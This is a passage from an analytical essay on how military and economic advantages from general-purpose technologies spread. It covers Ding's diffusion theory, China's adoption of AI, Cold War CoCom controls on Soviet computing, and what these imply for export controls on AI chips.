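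The US military had to change its doctrine, training and command structure to make good use of the hardware. After Vietnam the army rewrote its doctrine so that ground and air forces would strike an enemy's rear areas while fighting at the front, and from the early 1980s it sent units to a training centre in the Californian desert for realistic mock battles. A 1986 law gave regional commanders firmer authority over forces from all the services. In 1991 one air commander could therefore issue a single daily schedule for thousands of flights, although the navy's carriers still could not receive it electronically and aircraft had to fly copies out to them.

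Iraq's troops were badly trained and its commanders made serious mistakes, so the quick victory in the 1991 Gulf War is weak evidence of how much computers contributed. But the war does help date when computers became useful to the military. It came 46 years after ENIAC and 20 years after the first microprocessor, close to the lags that economists found for computers in the civilian economy.

### Who can copy a military advantage?

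A technology that takes a long time to adopt gives its leader a lasting edge only if rivals are slow to adopt it too. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. He calls this "adoption-capacity theory". An innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot per unit, especially when it has no commercial market, or if it forces an armed force to rethink its purpose and who holds status in it. Nuclear weapons were expensive but easy to fit into existing organisations, so they widened the gap between major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers were both expensive and hard to fit into existing organisations. Most navies gave up on them, relied on American protection, or bought submarines and missiles to sink them.

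The carrier also shows how an inventor can lose its lead. Britain built the first one in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Something similar happened on land. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) points out that every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and Prussia was the first to combine them to move and supply large armies quickly. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, just as Germany did, but Germany had a better idea of how to use them together and defeated France in six weeks.

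Horowitz's theory works best for a particular innovation, such as carrier warfare, and for why a leading military might mishandle it. Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis explains why one country does better across hundreds of applications. A country could have the world's strongest AI industry but an air force run by pilots who don't want drones. Horowitz blames such bureaucratic politics for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself.

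The two accounts do differ on whether a technology driven by civilian markets evens out military power. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that a technology's effect on world politics depends partly on how far the public sector drives it. Ding and Dafoe quote him as saying that general-purpose technology "has a greater leveling effect" than prestige projects such as space exploration, which need large public budgets. The mechanism is that firms sell what they make, competitors copy it, and governments can buy from either. For example, freight companies wanted railways for commercial reasons, so dense networks spread around the world and no army could keep a railway advantage for long.

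Horowitz makes the same levelling argument for AI, but only as one of two possibilities. In the other, the most important military systems have no civilian counterpart and are hard for rivals to copy. His main example is software that coordinates a battle at machine speed. He also wrote in 2018, well before the American chip controls, that computing costs might slow the spread of AI. If few countries could afford the hardware, advanced AI would pass between them only through deliberate trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. However, a trained system needs far less computing power to run than to create, so hardware costs would slow its spread less once somebody had copied the software.

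Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is only the start of adopting it. That seems right but incomplete, and much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the imitation lag from the adoption lag. Civilian markets can give many armed forces access to similar models within months, but those forces can still differ for decades in how they use them. However, access without deep adoption is sometimes enough to hurt a stronger enemy, and their theory explains little about such cases.

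*Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, raises a different objection to levelling. Scholars had often assumed that a rising power can close a military gap cheaply by copying the leader. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was easier a century ago, because weapons have since become exponentially more complex. They contrast Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to the Dreadnought, with China, which was struggling to match American fighter jets despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have it from experience and have never written it down. In War on the Rocks, they quote a line co-written by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". They add in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) that stolen blueprints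 do not spare a country the long trial and error of learning to build state-of-the-art weapons.

China has since built several hundred J-20 stealth fighters, and in late 2024 it flew prototypes of what look like their successors. Outsiders cannot say how the J-20 would fare against an American F-22, so this doesn't refute Gilli and Gilli, but the delay caused by complexity appears to have been temporary. Their argument applies better to some parts of AI than to others. Chip-making relies heavily on tacit knowledge, but a model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies it gets most of what the training run produced, though not the experience of fitting the model into a weapon.

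The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that governments need legal restrictions where technical barriers alone are too low to stop a technology from spreading. It also points out that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it cannot copy. On that reasoning, export controls are most useful for goods that are very hard to make but easy to ship, such as advanced chips.

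### Does war speed things up?

Rivalry seems to make countries adopt technology sooner. *Technological Change and the International System* uses two centuries of data and finds faster adoption when power is spread among more states. It attributes this to governments' fear of attack or coercion. But the data cover adoption by whole countries over long periods, so the finding may not apply to the more sudden shock of a war.

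Radar is the usual example of a technology that quickly became a military advantage. In the mid-1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy things. He replied that detecting aircraft looked more promising. By 1939 a chain of radar stations covered much of the British coast, and in the summer of 1940 it helped the air force send its outnumbered fighters where they were needed. The United States' wartime research agency then spent $128 million of its $457 million on radar and ways of defeating it, more than on anything else. Interrogations of German gunners and radar scientists suggested that Allied jamming and deception cut the effectiveness of anti-aircraft fire by 70 to 75 percent.

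All of this happened about half a century after Hertz's demonstration, in countries that already had radio factories, telephone networks and thousands of trained engineers. Britain did most of its work before the fighting started, under the threat of war. Germany also had good radar sets in 1939, but Britain had built a network of telephone lines, plotting rooms and controllers that turned radar readings into orders for pilots within minutes.

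Armies adopted drones even faster in Ukraine, taking months where the US Navy had taken fifteen years with radio. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, soldiers on both sides began using small commercial quadcopters for reconnaissance and soon rigged them to drop grenades. By 2023 both armies were flying cheap racing-style drones into vehicles and trenches, and in 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. When jamming cut the radio links, engineers changed frequencies or controlled the drones through fibre-optic cables that trailed behind them.

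Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones is a problem for any claim that military adoption is always slow. It is a smaller problem for Ding and Dafoe's argument, because the drones came out of a consumer industry that had spent more than a decade making motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers cheap. Much of that industry was in China, however, and supplied both sides. Ukraine therefore got a great deal of military value from an industrial base it did not own. Russia's experience in 1914 would not lead one to expect this, but the parts Ukraine needed kept arriving. Drones also made the contest more even, as Drezner and Horowitz describe, by letting an army short of shells and aircraft destroy tanks with weapons that cost a few hundred dollars each.

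So war shortens the time it takes to develop a single application when the components already exist and soldiers can see at once whether it works. Whether war speeds the spread of a whole technology depends on the country. Britain's Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers grew to 158,000 officers and men by May 1945, three years after its founding, but it recruited from a population that had lived with electricity for decades. Russia had strong reasons to electrify in 1914, but its electrification went backwards because the war cut it off from foreign suppliers before it had any domestic ones.

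A single application can still decide a campaign decades before the wider technology has finished spreading. A two-year delay to Britain's radar would have left the stations unready in the summer of 1940, and that would have mattered even though the army's electrification was going to take until the 1950s.

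## Does the country that adopts a technology most widely overtake its inventor?

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), and in an article the same year in *International Studies Quarterly*, that a technological revolution favours the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if another country invented it. He thinks the most important requirement for this is a large supply of ordinary engineers. He makes a good historical case that wide adoption matters, but a weaker one that adopters overtake inventors, because in all three of his main examples the winner also helped pioneer the technology he credits for its success.

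### Leading industries or wide use

Ding argues against leading-sector theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Leading sectors are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or consumer electronics in the 1980s. In this theory, the country that creates one exports its products at a high profit until others learn to make them, and reinvests the money. Ding told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the theory almost treats a national economy as a firm with a new product.

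He thinks the reasoning fails for general-purpose technologies. A field as broad as electricity has too many inventors for one country to dominate, and most of the gains come in the industries that use it. Those industries first have to reorganise, as factories did when they took out their shafts and belts. A country gets ahead by doing this slow work sooner, and in more industries, than its rivals. If its productivity then grows faster for decades, it ends up with a large, advanced economy that it can turn into military strength and influence.

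Ding argues that some countries adopt technologies more widely because of their "skill infrastructure", the education and training that widen the pool of people with the engineering skills a technology requires. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says it relieves shortages of skilled people and helps the makers and users of a technology share what they learn. It often takes the form of a new discipline, such as mechanical engineering after mechanisation or computer science after the computer. A discipline turns what a few experts know into standard methods that an average graduate can apply. Ding therefore writes in his book that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most", a line quoted in EIG's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024).

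The two theories lead to different expectations:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, after many industries have adapted |
| What gives a country its advantage | Inventing first and keeping the profits for a while | Spreading the technology further and faster at home |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
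| Whose skills matter most | Leading scientists and inventors | Ordinary engineers and technicians |

A country that leads in new industries tends to use new technology widely as well, so the effects of the two are often hard to tell apart. The most informative cases are countries that did one without the other, which for Ding are Germany before the First World War and Japan in the 1980s.

### Three industrial revolutions

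Cotton was Britain's leading sector in the first industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, but Ding gives more weight to cheap iron, which let workshops build machines for many industries. Steam is unlikely to have been the main source of Britain's advantage, since Crafts found that it did little for British productivity before about 1850. Britain also had no clear lead in great inventors, since France was producing many of the major breakthroughs too. Ding draws on economic historians who think Britain's advantage was a higher average level of technical skill among the mechanics and machinists who put iron machinery to work.

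Ding credits the mechanics' institutes, among other institutions, which offered working men evening lectures. But these institutes spread only from the 1820s, so apprenticeship and workshop experience must explain much of Britain's earlier lead. Cotton mills were also among the heaviest users of the new machinery, which makes it difficult to separate the growth of cotton from the spread of mechanisation. Ding's claim about Britain is fairly modest. He told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy institute, that he was explaining how technology contributed to Britain's rise, not giving a complete account of why it became a great power.

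The second case runs from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Germany led in the most advanced chemicals, and American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Under leading-sector theory, Germany should have displaced Britain. Ding attributes American success to interchangeable parts. Improved machine tools cut metal precisely enough that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product, so the owner of a broken rifle could replace one piece instead of the whole gun. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Land-grant universities, which states founded with federal help to teach practical subjects, trained mechanical engineers all over the country.

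Electricity cannot explain this change of leadership, because American factories got their large gains from it only in the 1920s. So Ding's second case, like his first, rests on a technology other than the usual three of steam, electricity and computers. He may still be right about interchangeable parts, but going beyond those three gives a historian some freedom to pick a technology that fits the country that took the lead.

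The United States also had abundant minerals and a huge home market, either of which might have put it ahead without better training. It was behind in chemistry but not in interchangeable manufacturing. In the 1850s the British government bought American machine tools for its rifle factory at Enfield. Ding told The Wire China that the American advantage lay less in making better machines than in how eagerly the country used them. That may be true, but interchangeable manufacturing isn't a case of a country using someone else's invention to overtake the inventor.

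Japan is Ding's third case, and the one that fits leading-sector theory least. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. Ding told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that more Americans in a late-1980s poll were worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japan's productivity had risen from about 30 percent of the American level to 90 or 95 percent, according to figures he has given in interviews, but it stalled in the 1990s.

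Ding's best evidence is that Japan's total factor productivity kept growing as fast as America's in industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. He connects this to a shortage of software engineers in Japan. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally and built up a few elite departments, while American universities set their own courses and the United States attracted programmers from abroad.

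In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, the international relations scholar David Kang offers a simpler explanation for why Japan did not overtake the United States. He argues that Japan had far fewer people, so it was never likely to have the larger economy, and that its politicians and voters were too comfortable to reform. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger by his measure of power, which combines the size of an economy with its efficiency. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.

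This answers the point about population better than the one about reform. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. Japan's property and stock-market bubble burst around 1990, and its banks then kept many insolvent firms alive, especially in construction, retail and other services that faced little foreign competition. Electronics makers sold worldwide and had to stay efficient. A banking crisis could therefore produce a split between industries similar to the one Ding attributes to computers and software skills. Both causes probably contributed, but comparing two countries isn't enough to determine how much each mattered.

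No country overtook the inventor in this case either. The United States pioneered the computer and stayed ahead by using computers widely. Germany and Japan do show that a country can lead the most admired industries of its day without gaining the most productive economy.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding applies the same distinction to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, an article first published online in 2023. He argues that people who call China a science and technology superpower look mostly at its capacity to produce new inventions and too little at its capacity to spread them. To measure the two separately, he sorted the indicators from global science and technology indexes into two groups.

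The innovation group included research spending by a country's top three firms and the reputation of its top three universities. The diffusion group included how far information technology had spread through the economy, how many businesses used cloud computing, and how closely universities worked with industry. China ranked, on average, around tenth in the world for innovation and in the forties for diffusion. If productivity growth depends mainly on diffusion, forecasts that rely on the innovation figures will be too optimistic about China.

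He also counted the universities that could train competent AI engineers, deliberately setting a low bar of at least one researcher with a paper at an established AI conference. He told The Wire China that the United States had 159 and China had 29, but had earlier given ChinaTalk figures of about 400 and 100. The totals therefore depend heavily on the counting method, though the US total is at least four times China's in both cases.

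Ding uses the Soviet Union as a warning. It had more people with science doctorates than any other country, spent heavily on research and launched the first satellite. But Ding cites a 1969 CIA report that found the country had no quick, natural process for spreading new methods from one enterprise to the next. Planners could concentrate resources on a single goal such as Sputnik, but they couldn't get thousands of enterprises to find their own uses for computers. Ding sees this as a cause of stagnant productivity and ultimately of the Soviet collapse. That is a lot to attribute to diffusion alone, since planning did so much other damage.

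China only partly resembles the Soviet Union, because most Chinese firms operate in markets. Ding approves of China's long shift towards letting local governments make technology policy, but worries that the Communist Party's recent return to central direction will slow the adoption of AI. His example is Beijing's push for a standard AI degree across the university system, whereas American universities would each decide for themselves.

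The gap between the two rankings is probably real, but the choice of indicators makes it look more specific to China than it is. A country of 1.4 billion people is likely to have three excellent universities and three firms with enormous research budgets. Measures of how widely businesses use technology reflect average income, and China is still much poorer than the countries above it. India would probably show a similar gap. Ding himself told The Wire China that wealthier countries adopt new technology faster, partly because their firms have more to spend. Whatever part of the gap income explains should shrink as China grows richer, even if its universities and politics do not change.

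### Payments, electric cars and robots

China has adopted some technologies very quickly, which seems to contradict the idea that it has an adoption deficit. Ding has replied to most of these examples. Mobile payments and food-delivery apps spread quickly because they were cheap, served a huge population and, in the case of payments, didn't have to displace credit cards. High-speed rail spread because the government was willing to pay for it. He argues that neither route works well for cloud computing or industrial software, because each firm has to decide for itself that the purchase is worth the money.

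He told China Leadership Monitor that the excitement over Chinese electric vehicles falls into the "leading sector" trap. Electric vehicles have one main use, transport. His test is which technology changes the other. Advances in AI are changing how firms make and run electric cars, while advances in electric cars do little for AI. This is a reasonable reply, since Japan also had a widely admired car industry.

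Industrial robots are a harder case for Ding. China has installed about half of the world's new ones in recent years. Robots also do many different jobs in many kinds of factory, and there is evidence that they belong with the great general-purpose technologies. In a footnote in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, Ding (2022) cites a study of 17 countries in which robots accounted for 15 percent of productivity growth between 1993 and 2007, which its authors thought comparable to steam's contribution. His paper concentrates on AI for reasons of space, and because robotics increasingly depends on AI. But if robots are a general-purpose technology, China is already spreading one through its factories quickly, with plenty of encouragement from the state.

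The robots also illustrate Drezner's complaint in the roundtable. He argues that if nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has had its effect, the theory explains the past but is little help with the present. Ding answers that researchers can spot candidates early, for example with Petralia's method of checking how many different fields a technology appears in across patents. Ding's own 2022 paper gives some reason for caution, since on patents from 2005 to 2010 the method ranked television first and image analysis, a field close to modern AI, sixth.

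### Are skills the cause?

Ding argues that skills lead to wide adoption, and that wide adoption leads to economic leadership. The book tests the first link with three historical cases and with statistics from many countries on software engineering and computer use. It tests the second link only with the historical cases, and in one of them the leading country kept its lead.

Even the first link, from skills to adoption, is hard to isolate. Ding acknowledges that other things speed adoption, including income, competition, shared technical standards and the absence of old institutions with something to lose. He told ChinaTalk that he concentrates on skills partly because they cut across industries and he can measure them, whereas the strength of vested interests varies by industry. These are sensible reasons to study skills, but they don't show that skills matter more than the other factors.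 Adoption may also increase skills, because young people train as software engineers where firms are already hiring them.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also in the roundtable, want to know in advance which kinds of training will work. Otherwise, anyone can conclude from a country's wide adoption of a technology that its training must have been good. Ding concedes that he has not specified this. He says that the form of training has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but its function is still to broaden engineering knowledge. David and Wright give him some independent support, because they also used schooling to help explain why British factories gained less from electricity than American ones.

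### What a lead in frontier models is worth

According to Ding's theory, a lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, has little economic value unless it helps the leader's ordinary businesses use AI sooner or better. He doesn't expect any one country to have all the frontier firms. A country that keeps up with research elsewhere can adopt breakthroughs made there, and fitting AI into hospitals and factories will take longer than a lead of several months lasts.

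The model people adopt may not be the best one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that users liked the Chinese company DeepSeek's models because they were free, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. An insurer that rebuilds its claims department around a slightly older model may gain more than a competitor that buys access to the newest one without reorganizing its work.

Ding admitted to ChinaTalk that his forecast of several decades might be "a bit outdated" for software, but said studies had so far found the wait only slightly shorter. He told EIG that others could reasonably think AI is different because it may help to improve itself, but he expected that people would still have to deploy and monitor such systems and organisations would still have to adapt.

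Ding's view assumes that deploying AI will keep requiring many skilled people. He accepts that the skills may change, and that using AI agents well might come to depend more on clear communication than on engineering. But if the models could do the ordinary engineer's work themselves, a country with few engineers could make up the shortage by running more copies of the models, and the quality of its models would matter much more than his theory implies. None of his three cases can settle this, because machine tools and computers still needed people to install them and find uses for them.

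The theory also covers only some of the advantages a lead might bring. Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that his argument was about economic competition and applied less to other ways AI could affect national security. For example, a small team with a better model for finding software flaws could do serious damage before most firms in either country had changed how they work.

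## What did Cold War export controls do to Soviet computing?

Western export controls probably set Soviet computing back a few years, mainly in chips and chipmaking equipment, but they were not the main reason it fell behind. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western computer technology, legally and illegally, and copied the world's most successful family of computers. It then built too few copies, maintained them badly and often left them idle.

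### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada, West Germany, Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia followed in the 1980s. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body that was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. American aid gave it force in the early years because a US law let Washington cut off aid to allies that sold embargoed goods, although it never did so.

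Members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Members agreed to embargo the most sensitive goods on it, limit the quantities of others, and report sales of the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. In 1976 it had 149.

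A government could ask for an exception on behalf of a firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item. Representatives considered these requests every week, and approval had to be unanimous. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, yet it made about half the requests, probably because American firms dominated the computer industry.

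The Soviet Union also evaded the controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) reports that the KGB set up a directorate in 1963 to acquire Western technology and had about a thousand agents doing so by the early 1980s. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes dummy companies that bought computers legally in the West and smuggled them east. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

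### Copying the IBM System/360

Soviet computing started well. In 1951 engineers completed the MESM, the first computer in continental Europe to store its program in memory, two years after Britain's first. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) explains that Soviet leaders then kept treating computers mainly as calculators for scientists and engineers, while American firms found a much larger market in routine office work. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 machines in about 15 years, whereas IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them.

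In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Customers who outgrew a small machine could move to a larger one without rewriting their programs. The Soviet Ural-10 series was an attempt at such a family, but it was hard to program and poorly suited to office work. In December 1967 Moscow announced another family, which became known as Ryad, and by 1969 it had brought in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. National pride was a reason to choose a home-grown design, but East Germany, which was already copying IBM, argued for the 360 because it was proven and came with a vast stock of software.

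The engineers used their own components to build computers that executed the same instructions as IBM's, rather than copying IBM's machines part by part, so that IBM's software would run on them with little change. That software had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars. Goodman saw no effective way to withhold it, because thousands of installations around the world had copies and several Soviet-bloc countries had legally bought 360s. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) likewise concluded that technical information about IBM's designs had helped more than the study of IBM hardware.

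Copying the IBM 360 took the Soviet bloc about as long as IBM had needed to develop it. The first prototypes of the copy, called the Ryad, appeared in 1971, and the first production model went back to its factory in Minsk for redesign within two months. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a computing history, the plan was to have 35,000 Ryads running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. IBM had built that many 360s by 1970. Goodman estimated in 1979 that several thousand Ryads were working.

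The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the lag by comparing the dates on which equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Product | American lead, mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes, including Ryad | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

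First delivery dates show the imitation lag, but not how many customers got a machine or how well it worked. For mainframes, the CIA added about four years to the lag to account for quantity, quality and value for money. Non-communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Low output also held back quality, because chipmakers learn which steps cause faults by making chips in very large numbers.

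### Was the embargo to blame?

Much of the trouble with Soviet computing had little to do with foreign suppliers. Goodman explains that planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many central processors it built, so managers neglected printers and disk drives and had almost no reason to help customers. Planners also assigned customers to suppliers, and the customers could not switch. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its Ryad computer in a room without air conditioning. The machine overheated, and the institute used it for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen.

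Software suffered from the same lack of service. Most organisations had to write their own applications, and the libraries that were supposed to collect and share programs rarely worked. Because of secrecy, engineers often repeated one another's work without knowing it, and travel restrictions kept them from meeting Western specialists. Officials also worried that widespread computers would weaken their control of information, and factory managers worried that a computer might leave auditors a record of the unofficial deals they relied on to get supplies.

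The embargo and these domestic problems operated at the same time, so the overall lag doesn't show how much each contributed. Cases where the Soviet Union did get the technology are more informative. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant type of computer memory. The factory came with extensive documentation and could produce 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. This is one factory in its early days, but it shows how little foreign equipment helped without good domestic suppliers.

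An embargo can limit how many computers a country has, but it also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union left some of its computers unused. Goodman thought that by 1979 the country was making more computers than it could properly support. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) gives the findings of a 1986 conference where a group of American experts reached a similar conclusion. Goodman was one of them, so their conclusion isn't independent of his. The group put the Soviet lag in information technology at five to ten years or more, thought the lag in using it was even larger, and named the economic system as the main obstacle.

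Like the Soviet Union, East Germany had a planned economy and faced the embargo, but its Ryad model ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a small Soviet model. Goodman thinks greater contact with Western specialists helped the East Europeans. If so, central planning does not fully explain the Soviet Union's difficulties, and its isolation, which was partly Moscow's own choice, also mattered.

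The evidence for the embargo's effect is better in chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite a US Defense Department calculation, based on documents from a Soviet defector, that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If these acquisitions helped that much, lack of access must have been holding Soviet chipmakers back, and a tighter embargo would have held them back for longer, though people usually quote the figure to show that the embargo leaked. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export-control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Both figures come from officials with a stake in stricter controls, so even "a few years" is a rough guess.

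The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* gives the controls far more credit, arguing that they played a critical role in the West's victory. It points out that Russia in 1989 looked more like early-1950s America than the modern West. Either a successful embargo or the failure of central planning could explain that.

Historians might settle more of this by using Soviet archives to compare factories that received Western equipment with similar ones whose orders CoCom blocked. They could check whether the factories with Western equipment produced more and better computers, but would also need to know what the others did instead. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. The embargo may therefore have done some of its damage indirectly, for example by encouraging the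 Soviet government to avoid ties with the Western industry.

### Why the allies found it hard to keep up

Lind and Mastanduno argue that narrow controls tend to expand, and that allies become less willing to enforce them as the controls expand. Civilian technology supports armed forces, so officials can always find a reason to restrict more of it. Crises also create pressure to punish the rival. After trucks from a Soviet plant that used Western equipment carried troops into Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Members of Congress also watched for any sale that made an administration look weak.

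The worst dispute concerned a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and honour their contracts. The sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union but caused a crisis in NATO.

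Rules that apply to foreign companies can also drive customers away. When the United States restricted goods containing American satellite parts, foreign manufacturers began designing products without those parts. American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005.

### Supercomputer limits that ordinary chips overtook

CoCom disbanded in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is looser because each member decides for itself what to sell. The United States kept its own limits on high-performance computers, which can simulate nuclear explosions and help break codes. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that such machines were once easy to control because there were few of them and American firms made almost all of them. When Japan became the other major producer,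 the two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales.

Officials set the limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit office, notes that this measures raw speed, not how well a computer performs a particular task. In the early 1990s, the stricter rules for supercomputers started at 195 MTOPS. By the summer of 1993, according to Washington Monthly, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce chips that would reach about 200 MTOPS, enough for a single commercial chip to count as a supercomputer under the rules.

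The government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994 and commissioned a study of what to do next. *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, recommended basing limits on the computing power that important military applications needed, while accepting that some computers had become impossible to control. Under this approach, a limit can be useful only if those applications need more power than widely available machines provide.

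From 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed a licence for computers above the following limits.

| Date announced or introduced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
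| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of them would reach 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

Better chips explain only part of the increase; officials were also loosening the policy. Between 1993 and 2002 the speed of a leading chip rose about 32-fold, from 200 to 6,500 MTOPS, while the limit rose about 127-fold from its 1994 level. Manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that matched the performance of a bigger machine. A House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this.

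Checking where computers went was difficult too. Sixteen IBM machines reached a Russian nuclear-weapons laboratory without the required licences, and a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military institute. China allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998. In January 2002 a US official put the backlog of checks at about 700, some of them for computers that no longer needed controlling.

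An export control can still work after its limit is raised. If a weapons designer needs a certain amount of computing power, the control loses its purpose once computers that powerful are widely sold. But if two countries are competing to build the best AI model, their relative compute is what matters. A limit that rises with the best chips could keep a rival behind for years, as long as it stays well above what the rival can buy or make elsewhere. The limits of the 1990s did not stay above that level, because they followed machines that were becoming ordinary commercial products.

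### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than the goods on CoCom's lists. CoCom had to restrict many kinds of machinery, and buyers could get some of it from neutral Sweden or Switzerland. By contrast, a few firms in the United States and allied countries dominate advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Emily Kilcrease, an analyst quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, says that almost every chip in the world depends on some American tools or design software. Chipmaking equipment is hard to copy, and the Yerevan factory shows that even a complete production line is little use without suitable materials. But chips are small enough to smuggle, and companies can link weaker ones together, as Chinese users did with computers in the 1990s.

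The politics of export controls are harder now than they were during the Cold War. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Soviet army threatened Western Europe directly, but China poses no such threat to the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. There is also no standing committee like CoCom to announce every member's controls at once, and Chinese firms have used the gap between American and allied announcements to stockpile equipment.

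China also has a competitive civilian industry, which the Soviet Union lacked. Its firms learned from foreign technology and went on to dominate solar panels and batteries. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls on China will be harder to sustain than CoCom's were and may speed up Chinese innovation.

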